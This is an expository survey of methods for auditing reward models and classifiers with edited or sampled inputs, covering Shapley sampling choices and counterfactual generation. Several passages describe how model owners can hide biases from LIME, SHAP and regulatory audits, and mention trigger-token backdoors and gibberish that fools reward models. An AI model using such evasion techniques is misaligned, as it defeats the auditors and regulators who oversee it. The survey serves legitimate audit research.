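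The pretrained model also affects a reward model's scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model with the same preference data and settings, then had them score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". In one run the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

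Preference datasets presumably contain few one-word answers, so the pretrained model's leanings would have more influence on how a reward model scores them. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also rank full responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the training data. Unusual and ordinary inputs therefore differ only in how much these leanings affect their scores.

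### Removing words from a text

The fullest argument about what such influences do to an explanation comes from work on text classifiers. To find out which words led a classifier to its answer, researchers commonly remove some words and record how far its confidence falls:

$$\text{importance} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\text{Replace}(x))_{\hat y}$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the probability the classifier gives to its original answer $\hat y$, and $\text{Replace}(x)$ is the text with the words removed or blanked out. The measured importance depends equally on both terms, and the second is computed on text that nobody would write.

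*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of "awful", a researcher replaces it with MASK, a placeholder token absent from the labelled data, and records the drop in the probability of a negative label. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but the first gives MASK 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "awful" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second. Both classifiers give "awful" the same probability, so the scores differ only because of a token that neither learned to classify.

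Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the random seed and to the model's prior, meaning its inclinations before it learns from the labelled data. Their classifier, BERT, was exposed to MASK during pretraining, so its reaction is not pure chance, but the token never appeared with a sentiment label. They support their claim about the seed with this example and with known facts about how sensitive neural networks are, but they do not measure how much explanations vary from seed to seed. The spread that Hooker and Mentch found among neural networks away from the data is closer to direct evidence.

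The team did measure how badly different ways of removing words disrupt a classifier. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random by five methods:

- telling the model's attention mechanism to ignore the tokens
- replacing them with MASK
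- deleting them and closing the gap
- replacing their internal representation with zeros
- filling the gaps with words that a language model considers likely, then averaging the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings

Each method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy come from the method, not the choice of words. The two best methods were ignoring the tokens and replacing them with MASK, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. Replacing the tokens with zeros was as much as 10.5 points worse than using MASK for BERT on film reviews. Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

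That last result is weak evidence against repairing audits with more natural text, because accuracy is a poor measure of how familiar a text is to the classifier. If "great" is removed from the review "a great film", a language model might well fill the gap with "terrible". A classifier that calls the new sentence negative is correct, but the experiment counts an error because the label is still positive. Lower accuracy could therefore mean that the filled-in texts have a different meaning, rather than that they are unfamiliar to the classifier.

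Hase and colleagues prefer to change the classifier. They also trained it on a second copy of every text in each batch, with the same label but 50% to 95% of the tokens removed, so that reduced texts were no longer new to it. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods of removal almost disappeared.

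Retraining changed the explanations a good deal. On one dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had picked as important lowered a normally trained classifier's confidence by 55.8 points, but the retrained one's by only 31.6. The team takes this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs can heavily influence such scores. The result is suggestive, but the retrained classifier is a different model that has learned to stay confident when most of a text is missing, so the 24-point gap doesn't show how much of the first model's fall in confidence was due to unfamiliarity.

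A developer could treat a reward model the same way by adding edited responses to its preference data. With enough judgements on long answers without lists, training could favour one of the functions $2L$, $2B$ and $2LB$ over the others. Hase and colleagues could reuse the original label for a shortened text, but an edited response may be better or worse than its original, so a person has to judge it again. An outside auditor cannot use this remedy because they cannot change the reward model.

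### When artificial text gives the right answer

Artificial probes do not always mislead. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models treat a text differently when a named entity in it, such as a person or place, is changed. Bias measurements on synthetic text correlated strongly with those on real text, and on that basis the team audited 16 models using about 1.9 billion data points.

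A strong correlation means that synthetic and real text tend to rank biases in the same order, but the sizes of the biases may still differ. The correlation would be perfect even if every synthetic estimate were double the real one. Swapping names also usually leaves a plausible sentence, whereas adding advice on avoiding detection to a refusal does not. Still, this is a lot of evidence that synthetic text can be good enough for finding biases, at least when the edit fits the surrounding text.

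Realistic edits can also be harder to check. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) argues that in research on the biases of AI judges, a measurement can be no sounder than the test texts it uses. The paper claims only that the faults in mechanical edits can be found, not that such edits are better overall. A script that doubles every space produces odd text, but anyone can confirm that it did nothing else. A fluent rewrite by a language model looks more like a real response, but it may also have changed the meaning, which is harder to check.

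### Hiding a bias from the test

The misleading results so far have all been accidental, but they can also be deliberate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that the owner of a biased classifier can make it look unbiased when it is examined with two of the most widely used explanation tools. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of one input. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by each one's average contribution when combined with different sets of the others.

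The team used three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with scores for their risk of reoffending; 1,994 American communities, with crime rates; and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each, they built a classifier that decided entirely on race or gender, then made a version meant to decide the same way on real cases while hiding this from LIME and SHAP. LIME stopped ranking the sensitive feature first in all test cases from the first two datasets and in 91% of those from the third. SHAP missed it in 84% to 100% of cases, and in about 70% in a second variant.

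The deception worked because altered copies look different from real data. In a plot of the COMPAS data (the Florida defendants), real and altered cases form two visibly different clouds of points. When altered cases were indistinguishable from real ones, both tools again ranked race as the most important feature. The deception was also less complete for SHAP than the headline figures suggest. On real cases, the classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones, but those built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases.

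*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on the Florida data with nearly identical results. The product of the LIME and SHAP scores resisted the deception somewhat better than either score alone, but the team tested it only against classifiers built to fool one tool or the other. An adversary could presumably build a classifier to fool the combination.

In a follow-up, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) similarly manipulated explanations that tell a person what would have to change for a better decision. The explanations appeared to require about as much change from one group as from another, yet far smaller changes could be enough for one of the groups. This did not depend on the model distinguishing altered data from real data, so more realistic edits would not be a complete defence against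 manipulation.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent reward model, one built to look unbiased on edited pairs while remaining biased on ordinary responses. The closest work concerns planted triggers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models whose preference between two responses can reverse when a particular token appears in the prompt. Edited responses are often recognisable too, so there is no obvious reason why a reward model could not be built to behave differently on them.

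Most reward-model audits are done by developers checking their own models or researchers checking open ones, so there is less motive to manipulate them. The risk is greater when a regulator or customer audits a company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that companies can usually tell when a regulatory audit is under way, which lets them manipulate it, on purpose or not. It proposes a protocol in which the company answers a large set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. If the queries the auditor used all contained edited responses and the rest contained ordinary ones, the company could guess which were which from the text alone. An audit of this kind would therefore need edited responses that look like ordinary ones.

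A milder version can happen without intent to deceive if the same language model writes both the training and test edits, as GPT-4o did for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### A trained model is a fixed function

Most of these concerns have a good reply, which is that a reward model is a fixed function from text to a number once training ends. If it scores a triple-spaced answer higher than a normal one, that is a true fact about the model, regardless of how much the seed or pretraining contributed to it or how rarely people write that way.

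Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the most careful version of this reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the inputs to an algorithm. Long answers may always come with lists in the world, but a researcher can set the two inputs independently, and the inputs cause the output regardless of how they came to be related outside the computer. They argue that to learn what an input does, the researcher should change it and leave the others as they are. Their first example has the same structure as $2L$. Two features are always equal and the function uses only one of them, so considering only realistic combinations gives the unused feature some of the credit.

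Auditors of reward models have good reason to test unrealistic responses. An auditor who considered only realistic ones could not tell $2L$ from $2B$, and would have no warning of how the reward model would score long prose answers if the policy began to write them. Scores on unrealistic responses can also be extreme enough that a developer would want to know about them anyway. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a leading Skywork reward model gave GPT-5's answers 17.5 on average and random tokens −3.4, but gave 43.8 to gibberish from an automated search.

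Hooker and Mentch's random forest did change its predictions when $x_2$ changed. Permutation importance therefore described the forest correctly and was wrong only about the relationship the forest was supposed to have learned.

Hase and colleagues concede that, for a single trained model, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", since replacing the words changed the prediction. Asking how the model would have reacted if it had been trained on such texts means asking about a different model. They therefore reject the usual complaint that the effects of unfamiliarity and missing information are hard to tell apart, and say that the case against explanations based on replacing words needs to be stronger.

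Their argument is about what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys one kind of information when its readers expect another. They suggest that people who are told a word was important expect to learn how the model learned from its training data to treat that word as evidence. Readers do not expect the answer to depend on a random seed or on a token that the model never learned to interpret. To the extent that it does, the explanation misleads even though every number in it is correct.

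This seems right, but it rests on a claim about readers that Hase and colleagues assert without testing. They also allow that different readers may understand explanations differently. Someone looking for security flaws, for instance, would want to know about a weakness that came from the seed, because the company will deploy the model with that seed.

Readers of a reward-model audit probably want to know what will happen when a developer uses the model to select responses or train a language model. Whether the reward model learned a behaviour from its data does not determine how much that behaviour matters in use. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues picked different responses because their seeds differed, which affects what users see even though nobody intended it. A preference for triple spaces, by contrast, would hardly matter even if the model had learned it from its data.

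The reply therefore defends only some conclusions. "This model's score falls by 2 when the list is removed from a long answer" is safe because it describes what the auditor did and saw. "This model learned to value lists" is a stronger claim, and the preference data may not have covered long answers without lists. The auditor could check it by repeating the edit on reward models trained on the same data from different seeds and, ideally, different pretrained models. If the effect changes sign among them, the data did not determine it. "Training with this model will produce more lists" needs evidence about the policy. In the example, it is true of all three reward models whenever the policy writes both kinds of answer, even though $2L$ does not reward lists.

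## Drawing replacements from the data distribution

When a probe removes part of an input, the auditor has to replace it with something. An auditor who distrusts scores on improbable inputs can try to avoid creating them by using conditional sampling, which draws replacements that are probable given the rest of the input. Interventional sampling ignores the rest of the input and draws replacements from the data at large. Researchers developed both methods in feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the features of its input, and they have argued for years about which is right.

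### Dividing a score among features

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In attribution, the players are features. Suppose an analyst reveals the features of an input one at a time, in random order, and notes how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

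$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a set that doesn't include feature $i$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output when the analyst knows only the features in $S$.

A model can't run on part of an input, so the analyst fills in the hidden features many times and averages the outputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, compare two value functions, which differ only in where the fillings come from:

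$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big]$$

The model is $f$, the revealed features are $x_S$, and the replacements for the other features are $x'_{\bar S}$. Interventional sampling takes the replacements from any data point, while conditional sampling takes them only from data points that share the revealed features. With either method, the Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

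The paper that introduced SHAP, the explanation tool that Slack and colleagues manipulated, defined it with conditional sampling, but the SHAP software used interventional sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with interventional sampling, and they wrote partly to stop others from switching the software to conditional sampling.

### What each kind of sampling reveals

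Suppose the earlier policy, which writes only long responses with a list ($L=B=1$) and short ones without ($L=B=0$), produces the two kinds equally often. A long response with a list scores 2 under all three reward models, $2L$, $2B$ and $2LB$. This is one point above the average score of 1, and that point has to be divided between length and the list.

With conditional sampling, knowing one feature determines the other. Once the analyst knows that the response is long, every sampled replacement includes a list, so the expected score rises from 1 to 2 and revealing the list adds nothing. Whichever feature is revealed first gets credit for the whole increase, so each gets 0.5 on average. All three reward models receive these same attributions, because the analyst never runs them on a long response without a list or a short one with a list.

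Interventional sampling does create those combinations. For $2L$, revealing the length raises the expected score from 1 to 2, whether the length is revealed first or second. Revealing the list never changes the expected score.

| Reward model | Expected score knowing only $L=1$ (interventional) | Expected score knowing only $B=1$ (interventional) | Interventional credit for length, list | Conditional credit for length, list |
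|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2L$ | 2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $2B$ | 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $2LB$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The realistic method therefore hides which feature the reward model uses, and the unrealistic one reveals it through responses that never occur. (The figures for $2LB$ assume that when both features are hidden, the analyst draws them together from one real response, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. Drawing them separately would lower the average score to 0.5 and give each feature 0.75.)

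Even interventional credit is a coarse summary. For any reward $aL+bB+cLB$ with $a+b+c=2$, the credit for length is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-b}{4}$. This gives 0.5 for $2LB$, for $L+B$, and also for $-5L-5B+12LB$, under which adding a list to a short answer lowers the reward by five points. These rewards can be distinguished by the scores of the two unusual responses, which are both 0 under $2LB$, 1 under $L+B$ and −5 under the last. An auditor who makes such responses should look at their scores separately as well as averaging them.

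The same thing happens with real data. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Interventional sampling, which can produce a husband who has never married, indicated that the network depended more on marital status than on the person's relationship to others in the household. Conditional sampling gave the two features equal credit because they are tightly correlated.

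### Learning which features go together

Conditional sampling is easy when there are few features and few possible values, since the analyst can look up data points that match. With more features, there may be no match. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues therefore propose two ways to learn the conditional average.

One way to draw replacements is to train a generator. An encoder compresses complete data points into short vectors, and a decoder turns the vectors back into data points. A second encoder receives only the revealed features and learns to produce similar vectors. Decoding these vectors gives plausible values for the hidden features, and the analyst runs the model being audited on the results.

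The other way does without fillings. The analyst trains a surrogate model $g$, which receives only the revealed features and tries to predict what the original model outputs on the complete input:

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x)-g(x_S)\big|^2$$

The conditional average minimises expected squared error, so $g(x_S)$ estimates $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly. In one test, a random forest predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. Exact matching was feasible here and gave an error of 0.0436, the lowest achievable. The error was 0.0441 for the surrogate, 0.0536 for the generator and 0.0634 for interventional sampling. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as the generator, but the analyst has to train a new surrogate for each model studied. These errors measure how well each method estimates the conditional average, not whether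 that average is the right thing to estimate.

The team also trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features in the drug data and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values. So conditional values describe how informative a feature is about the outcome, at least when the model is accurate.

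Their most persuasive experiment tested an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features lay close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the others, the first five features lay close to the opposite value from the rest. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the most credit. Explanations that used interventional sampling failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when the noise was greatest. Conditional sampling produced far fewer errors. Interventional sampling failed because mixing features from different points created new outliers, and the detector responded to those.

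A reward model that penalises incoherent text could mislead an auditor in the same way. If an editor adds a cheerful compliment to a solemn refusal, the score may fall because the two do not fit together, and the auditor may conclude that the reward model penalises compliments in general.

### Harder to game, but not immune

Realistic replacements should also make it harder for a company to hide a bias, because Slack and colleagues' deception depends on recognising altered inputs. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) tested this defence in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*. They point out that if an explanation tool replaces the price of a large house with prices drawn from the whole dataset, it will produce many large, cheap houses, which a model built to deceive can easily detect. They trained generators on the data so that large houses would mostly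 get high prices, and used these to supply the altered inputs for LIME and SHAP. The attacker's model could learn from the same generators, which made the test harder than Slack and colleagues' original one.

Both tools became more robust, but the most robust method was IME, an older way of estimating Shapley values that needed no changes. IME replaces features with values that already exist in the data, so an explanation can be made harder to fool without a learned generator.

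Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested a subtler way to hide a bias. They took a network trained on the census data and trained it further with a penalty for changing its prediction when someone's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. Interventional sampling gave sex no credit for the new network's predictions, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks. The team counts this as a failure of interventional sampling. But the new network presumably stopped responding to recorded sex and inferred the same information from other features, such as whether someone was a husband. If so, zero credit accurately describes the function, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that men and women with similar jobs get similar predictions.

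A developer could do the same to a reward model by replacing $2L$ with $2B$. Edits to length would no longer change the score, but long answers would still win as often as before.

Conditional sampling has its own weakness, according to Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. If the revealed features are a rare combination, every way of completing them is rare too, so a dishonest developer can change the model's behaviour there without much affecting its accuracy. The team built an income model that deliberately depended on sex, then trained it to have the opposite dependence on unusual inputs. The altered model agreed with the original on more than 99% of test cases. The measured importance of sex turned negative under interventional sampling. Under conditional sampling it fell by more than half, both with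 generated values for the hidden features and with a surrogate whose training the team had also tampered with.

### True to the model or true to the data

Besides objecting that conditional sampling credits unused features, such as the list under $2L$, Janzing and colleagues ran numerical tests on linear models. They take the correct credit for feature $j$ to be

$$\alpha_j\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

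its coefficient times its distance from the average. On simulated data and on readings from smartphone sensors, interventional estimates came closer to this than conditional ones did. These tests are less informative than they look. For a linear model the formula is exactly what interventional sampling yields, so anyone who prefers conditional values would reject it as the standard.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional sampling depends on the purpose, and give an example for each. In the first, a model predicts whether a borrower will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. The team ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under both methods, then set the features to their averages in ranked order and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much more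 with the interventional ranking, because some of the changes in the conditional ranking were to features that the model didn't use but that were correlated with ones it did.

In the other example, the team took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional sampling divided the attribution among the genes in each group and so recovered more of the 40 than interventional sampling did. But interventional sampling did about as well when used with a different linear model, one that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the calculations for conditional sampling took six hours.

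Chen and colleagues also show that conditional calculations can give credit to a feature the model does not use. They predicted deaths within five years among 25,535 Americans using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features received less. They consider this useful because it can show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

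An auditor who wants to know what a reward model computes is in much the same position as the loan applicant. A researcher who uses the reward model to learn what people like is closer to the biologist, and might reasonably want to divide the credit between length and lists if the data cannot separate them. Training is a mixed case because the policy, like the applicant, benefits from any change that raises the score, but it can learn only from changes that appear among its own samples.

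*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes another approach, which considers what else would change in the world if someone set one feature. If a common cause, such as the type of question, makes answers both long and list-like, then setting the length does not change the list, and the result equals the interventional one. If writing at length leads people to add lists, length also gets credit for the lists. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between these approaches as controversial.

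### Two compromises

Yeh and colleagues try to respect both the model and the data by multiplying the model's output by the probability of the input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

Here $x'$ is a fixed baseline, such as the average data point. An improbable combination has a $p$ close to zero, so the model's output on it hardly counts. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a list of conditions they consider desirable, including robustness to changes on improbable inputs. In their test with the income model, the importance attributed to sex fell only slightly after the manipulation. The method also takes relatively little computing time. For a set of photographs, its classifier took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate model.

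The drawback is that the method explains the product of the model $f$ and the data density $p$, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables and the model computes $e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product and gets no credit, although it is the only feature the model uses.

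Reward models raise an even more basic problem because their scores have no fixed zero. Suppose 60% of responses are short and plain and score 0, while 40% are long with lists and score 2. With the short response as the baseline, length and lists each get a credit of 0.4. Adding 100 to every score would change each feature's credit to −9.6, which is half of 102 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.6. The other value functions discussed here avoid this problem because they subtract one average score from another, which cancels any added constant.

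Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap instead. The analyst fills in the hidden features by interventional sampling, then discards any result outside a region $Z$ of plausible inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\big]$$

The $do$ means the analyst sets the revealed features by hand, so they do not influence the fillings. A classifier can mark out the region of plausible inputs. Enlarging this region brings the results closer to interventional values but gives less protection against odd behaviour on improbable inputs.

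In a simulation, the team used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depended only on the first. Conditional sampling ranked the second feature above the first for more than 30% of data points, the randomised form of Yeh and colleagues' method did so for about 20%, ManifoldShap for 4%, and interventional sampling for none. The team then altered the model outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. After this change, interventional sampling ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

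They also repeated the test of Slack and colleagues on the criminal-justice and crime datasets, but correlated race with the irrelevant features that the deceptive classifier used on altered inputs. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most data points and never ranked an irrelevant feature first. Each of the other methods ranked irrelevant features first more often than race. However, the deceptive classifier changed its behaviour exactly at the border of $Z$, the region that ManifoldShap also used. An outside auditor would have to guess where that border was, and might do worse.

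Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that ManifoldShap loses accuracy when plausible inputs are sparse, and the example of length and lists is an extreme case. After the analyst discards long responses without lists, every remaining long response has a list, so ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.5 for all three reward models, $2L$, $2B$ and $2LB$. Yeh and colleagues' method also divides the credit equally, because the mixed responses have a probability of zero. No method that uses only ordinary responses could distinguish the three reward models, because they score all of those responses identically.

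### Filling in missing words

Text has no short list of features, but a language model can supply probable words for a gap. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, do this for text classifiers, and it is the same gap-filling method that came out poorly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. To measure the importance of the word $x_i$, they hide it and ask BERT, which learned language by predicting hidden words, how likely each candidate $w$ is in its place. They then average the classifier's output over the candidates:

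$$f(x_{-i})=\sum_{w} p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

The importance of the original word is the drop from $f(x)$ to this average, which they measure in log-odds.

One example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Among more natural replacements, "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. "Not" lowers it to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average across replacements. Over 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral had an average importance of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

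The team also replaced the supposedly most important words with BERT's suggestions and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence. A lower score means a faster loss, which implies a better explanation. Their method scored 0.497 and padding scored 0.528.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the advantage and concluded that it came from the test, which relies on BERT as the method does. The paper added a simpler baseline that deletes a word without leaving a blank. When the test also deleted words, the ranking reversed. On film reviews, plain deletion scored 0.424 and BERT's replacements 0.473, where lower is better. A fairer test removed the words each method ranked as most important from the training data and trained new classifiers. The two methods performed about equally, and deletion was slightly better in the only comparison that reached statistical significance.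 Deletion also agreed better overall with the words that people had highlighted.

The more serious problem is built into the formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and let $f_{\text{other}}$ be the average output with other words in its place. On the plain probability scale, the measured importance is

$$f(x)-\big[q\,f(x)+(1-q)\,f_{\text{other}}\big]=(1-q)\,\big[f(x)-f_{\text{other}}\big],$$

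so the method multiplies the effect of changing the word by $1-q$. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Its measured importance can't exceed 0.0003, even if any other word would completely reverse the classifier's decision. Log-odds change the number but not the problem. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights three times, and the importance of such words stayed near zero each time. These words are not rare, since BERT guessed the hidden word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

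Realistic replacements helped when a probe removed a lot of text. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, which left little room for replacements to help. LIME deletes about half of the words, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved LIME's results in the retraining test, though it did not bring LIME's explanations closer to people's highlights. This suggests that realistic replacements would help an auditor of a reward model more after cutting whole paragraphs than after deleting a single word, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on reward scores.

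### Conditioning brings back confounding

The effect is also multiplied by $1-q$ when the auditor replaces a larger piece of a response. Suppose an auditor removes the list from a long answer and has the policy fill the gap. If the policy writes a list again 95% of the time, a list effect of 2 points will appear as 0.1. The auditor could keep only the 5% of fillings without a list, but those may be more conversational or less detailed, in which case the comparison would also include the effects of style and detail.

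The same problem affects the credit that conditional sampling assigns. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point if an answer is correct and 0.1 if it is long. Half of the policy's answers are long, and 90% of the long answers are correct, compared with 10% of the short ones. A long, correct answer scores 1.1, and the average answer scores 0.55.

| Sampling | Credit for length | Credit for correctness | Length's share |
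|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Conditional | 0.23 | 0.32 | 42% |

Length gets more credit under conditional sampling because long answers are likely to be correct. If the policy became equally accurate at both lengths, the conditional credit for length would fall to 0.05 without any change in the reward model.

If an auditor compared the policy's long answers with its short ones and let everything else vary as it normally does, the gap would be 0.9 points, nine times the effect of length. This is the naive estimator. Every response in the comparison is realistic, but the estimate has the confounding that edited pairs were meant to avoid.

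The auditor can do better by holding correctness fixed. One in ten short answers is correct, so the policy writes both long and short correct answers, and comparing them gives 0.1 without any unusual text. This works only for confounders the auditor has thought of and can measure. Each additional confounder held fixed also leaves fewer responses to compare. If a policy never writes a long answer without a list, holding length fixed leaves none.

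## Generating realistic counterfactual responses

Conditional sampling fills a gap in an existing response, but an auditor can also generate whole responses. A good counterfactual pair has fidelity (the attribute changed), minimality (nothing else changed) and realism (the policy could plausibly have written both responses). The table roughly rates four ways to produce such pairs. A fifth approach retrains the reward model so that edited responses are no longer out of distribution.

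| Method | Fidelity | Minimality | Realism | Used on reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled responses | Depends on the labels | Poor without matching | High | Yes, often as a baseline |
| Constrained rewriting | Usually high | Fairly high | Varies by attribute | Yes, the usual method |
| Reusing the policy's sampling noise | Moderate | Moderate | High for the altered policy | Apparently not |
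| Decoding guided by the reward model | No single attribute changes | Low | Low | Yes, to find failures |

### Sampling until the attribute appears

The most realistic option is to sample the policy on the target prompts, label each response for the attribute, and compare the scores of responses with and without it. Collecting $m$ examples of an attribute with prevalence $p$ takes about $m/p$ samples. Wang and colleagues found uncited quotations from officials in 1.6% of the unedited replies they labelled about made-up events, so collecting 200 examples would take about 12,500 samples. At a prevalence of 0.4%, it would take 50,000.

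Labelling errors matter more as the attribute gets rarer. Suppose a labelling model catches every real case but also flags 2% of the other responses. If 0.4% of 50,000 responses have the attribute, the model would flag 200 real cases and 996 false ones. The score gap between flagged and unflagged responses would be about a sixth of the true gap. The auditor would need a stricter second check, but only on the 1,196 flagged responses.

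Even with perfect labels, 200 examples give a fairly imprecise estimate. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is about $2/\sqrt{200}=0.14$, so an effect of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Edited pairs give more precise estimates because the two responses share most of their text, so much of the variation in their scores cancels.

Confounding also remains. Sampling each prompt many times removes differences between prompts, but replies to the same prompt still differ in other ways, such as whether they comply with a harmful request or refuse it. The auditor can match complying replies with complying replies, or use weights. Suppose the attribute appears in 20% of complying replies and 1% of refusals. To estimate its effect on the replies that have it, the auditor gives each reply without it a weight of

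$$\frac{e}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is the attribute's frequency among replies of that kind. A complying reply gets a weight of 0.25 and a refusal about 0.01, which gives the comparison group the same mix of refusals as the group with the attribute.

This weighting requires overlap between the replies with the attribute and those without it. If 99% of complying replies had the attribute, each of the remaining 1% would get a weight of 99, and a few replies would determine the result. If every complying reply had the attribute, there would be no complying replies without it to weight.

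An auditor who can't list every confounder might try to adjust for the whole text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain why this fails, using the example of how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. The text determines whether the email is polite, so the propensity score $e$ is 0 or 1 for every email and there is no overlap.

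Their solution is to reduce each text $y$ to two predictions:

$$\eta(y) = \big(Q(0,y),\,Q(1,y)\big)$$

In an audit, $Q(0,y)$ would be the predicted reward without the attribute and $Q(1,y)$ the predicted reward with it. A neural network learns both predictions from the sampled texts, and the auditor estimates $e$ from these two numbers instead of from the full text. A response with the attribute and one without it can have similar predictions, which makes them comparable.

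The method assumes that part of the text signals only the attribute, and that everything else relevant to the outcome occurs both with and without the attribute. If the attribute is flattery, a policy that flatters users every time it agrees with them would violate the second assumption, because agreement would never occur without flattery. Gui and Veitch also tested a simpler estimator that averages $Q(1,y)-Q(0,y)$ without using $e$. It was noticeably biased, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect. Their own method did much better, but they did not apply it to reward models.

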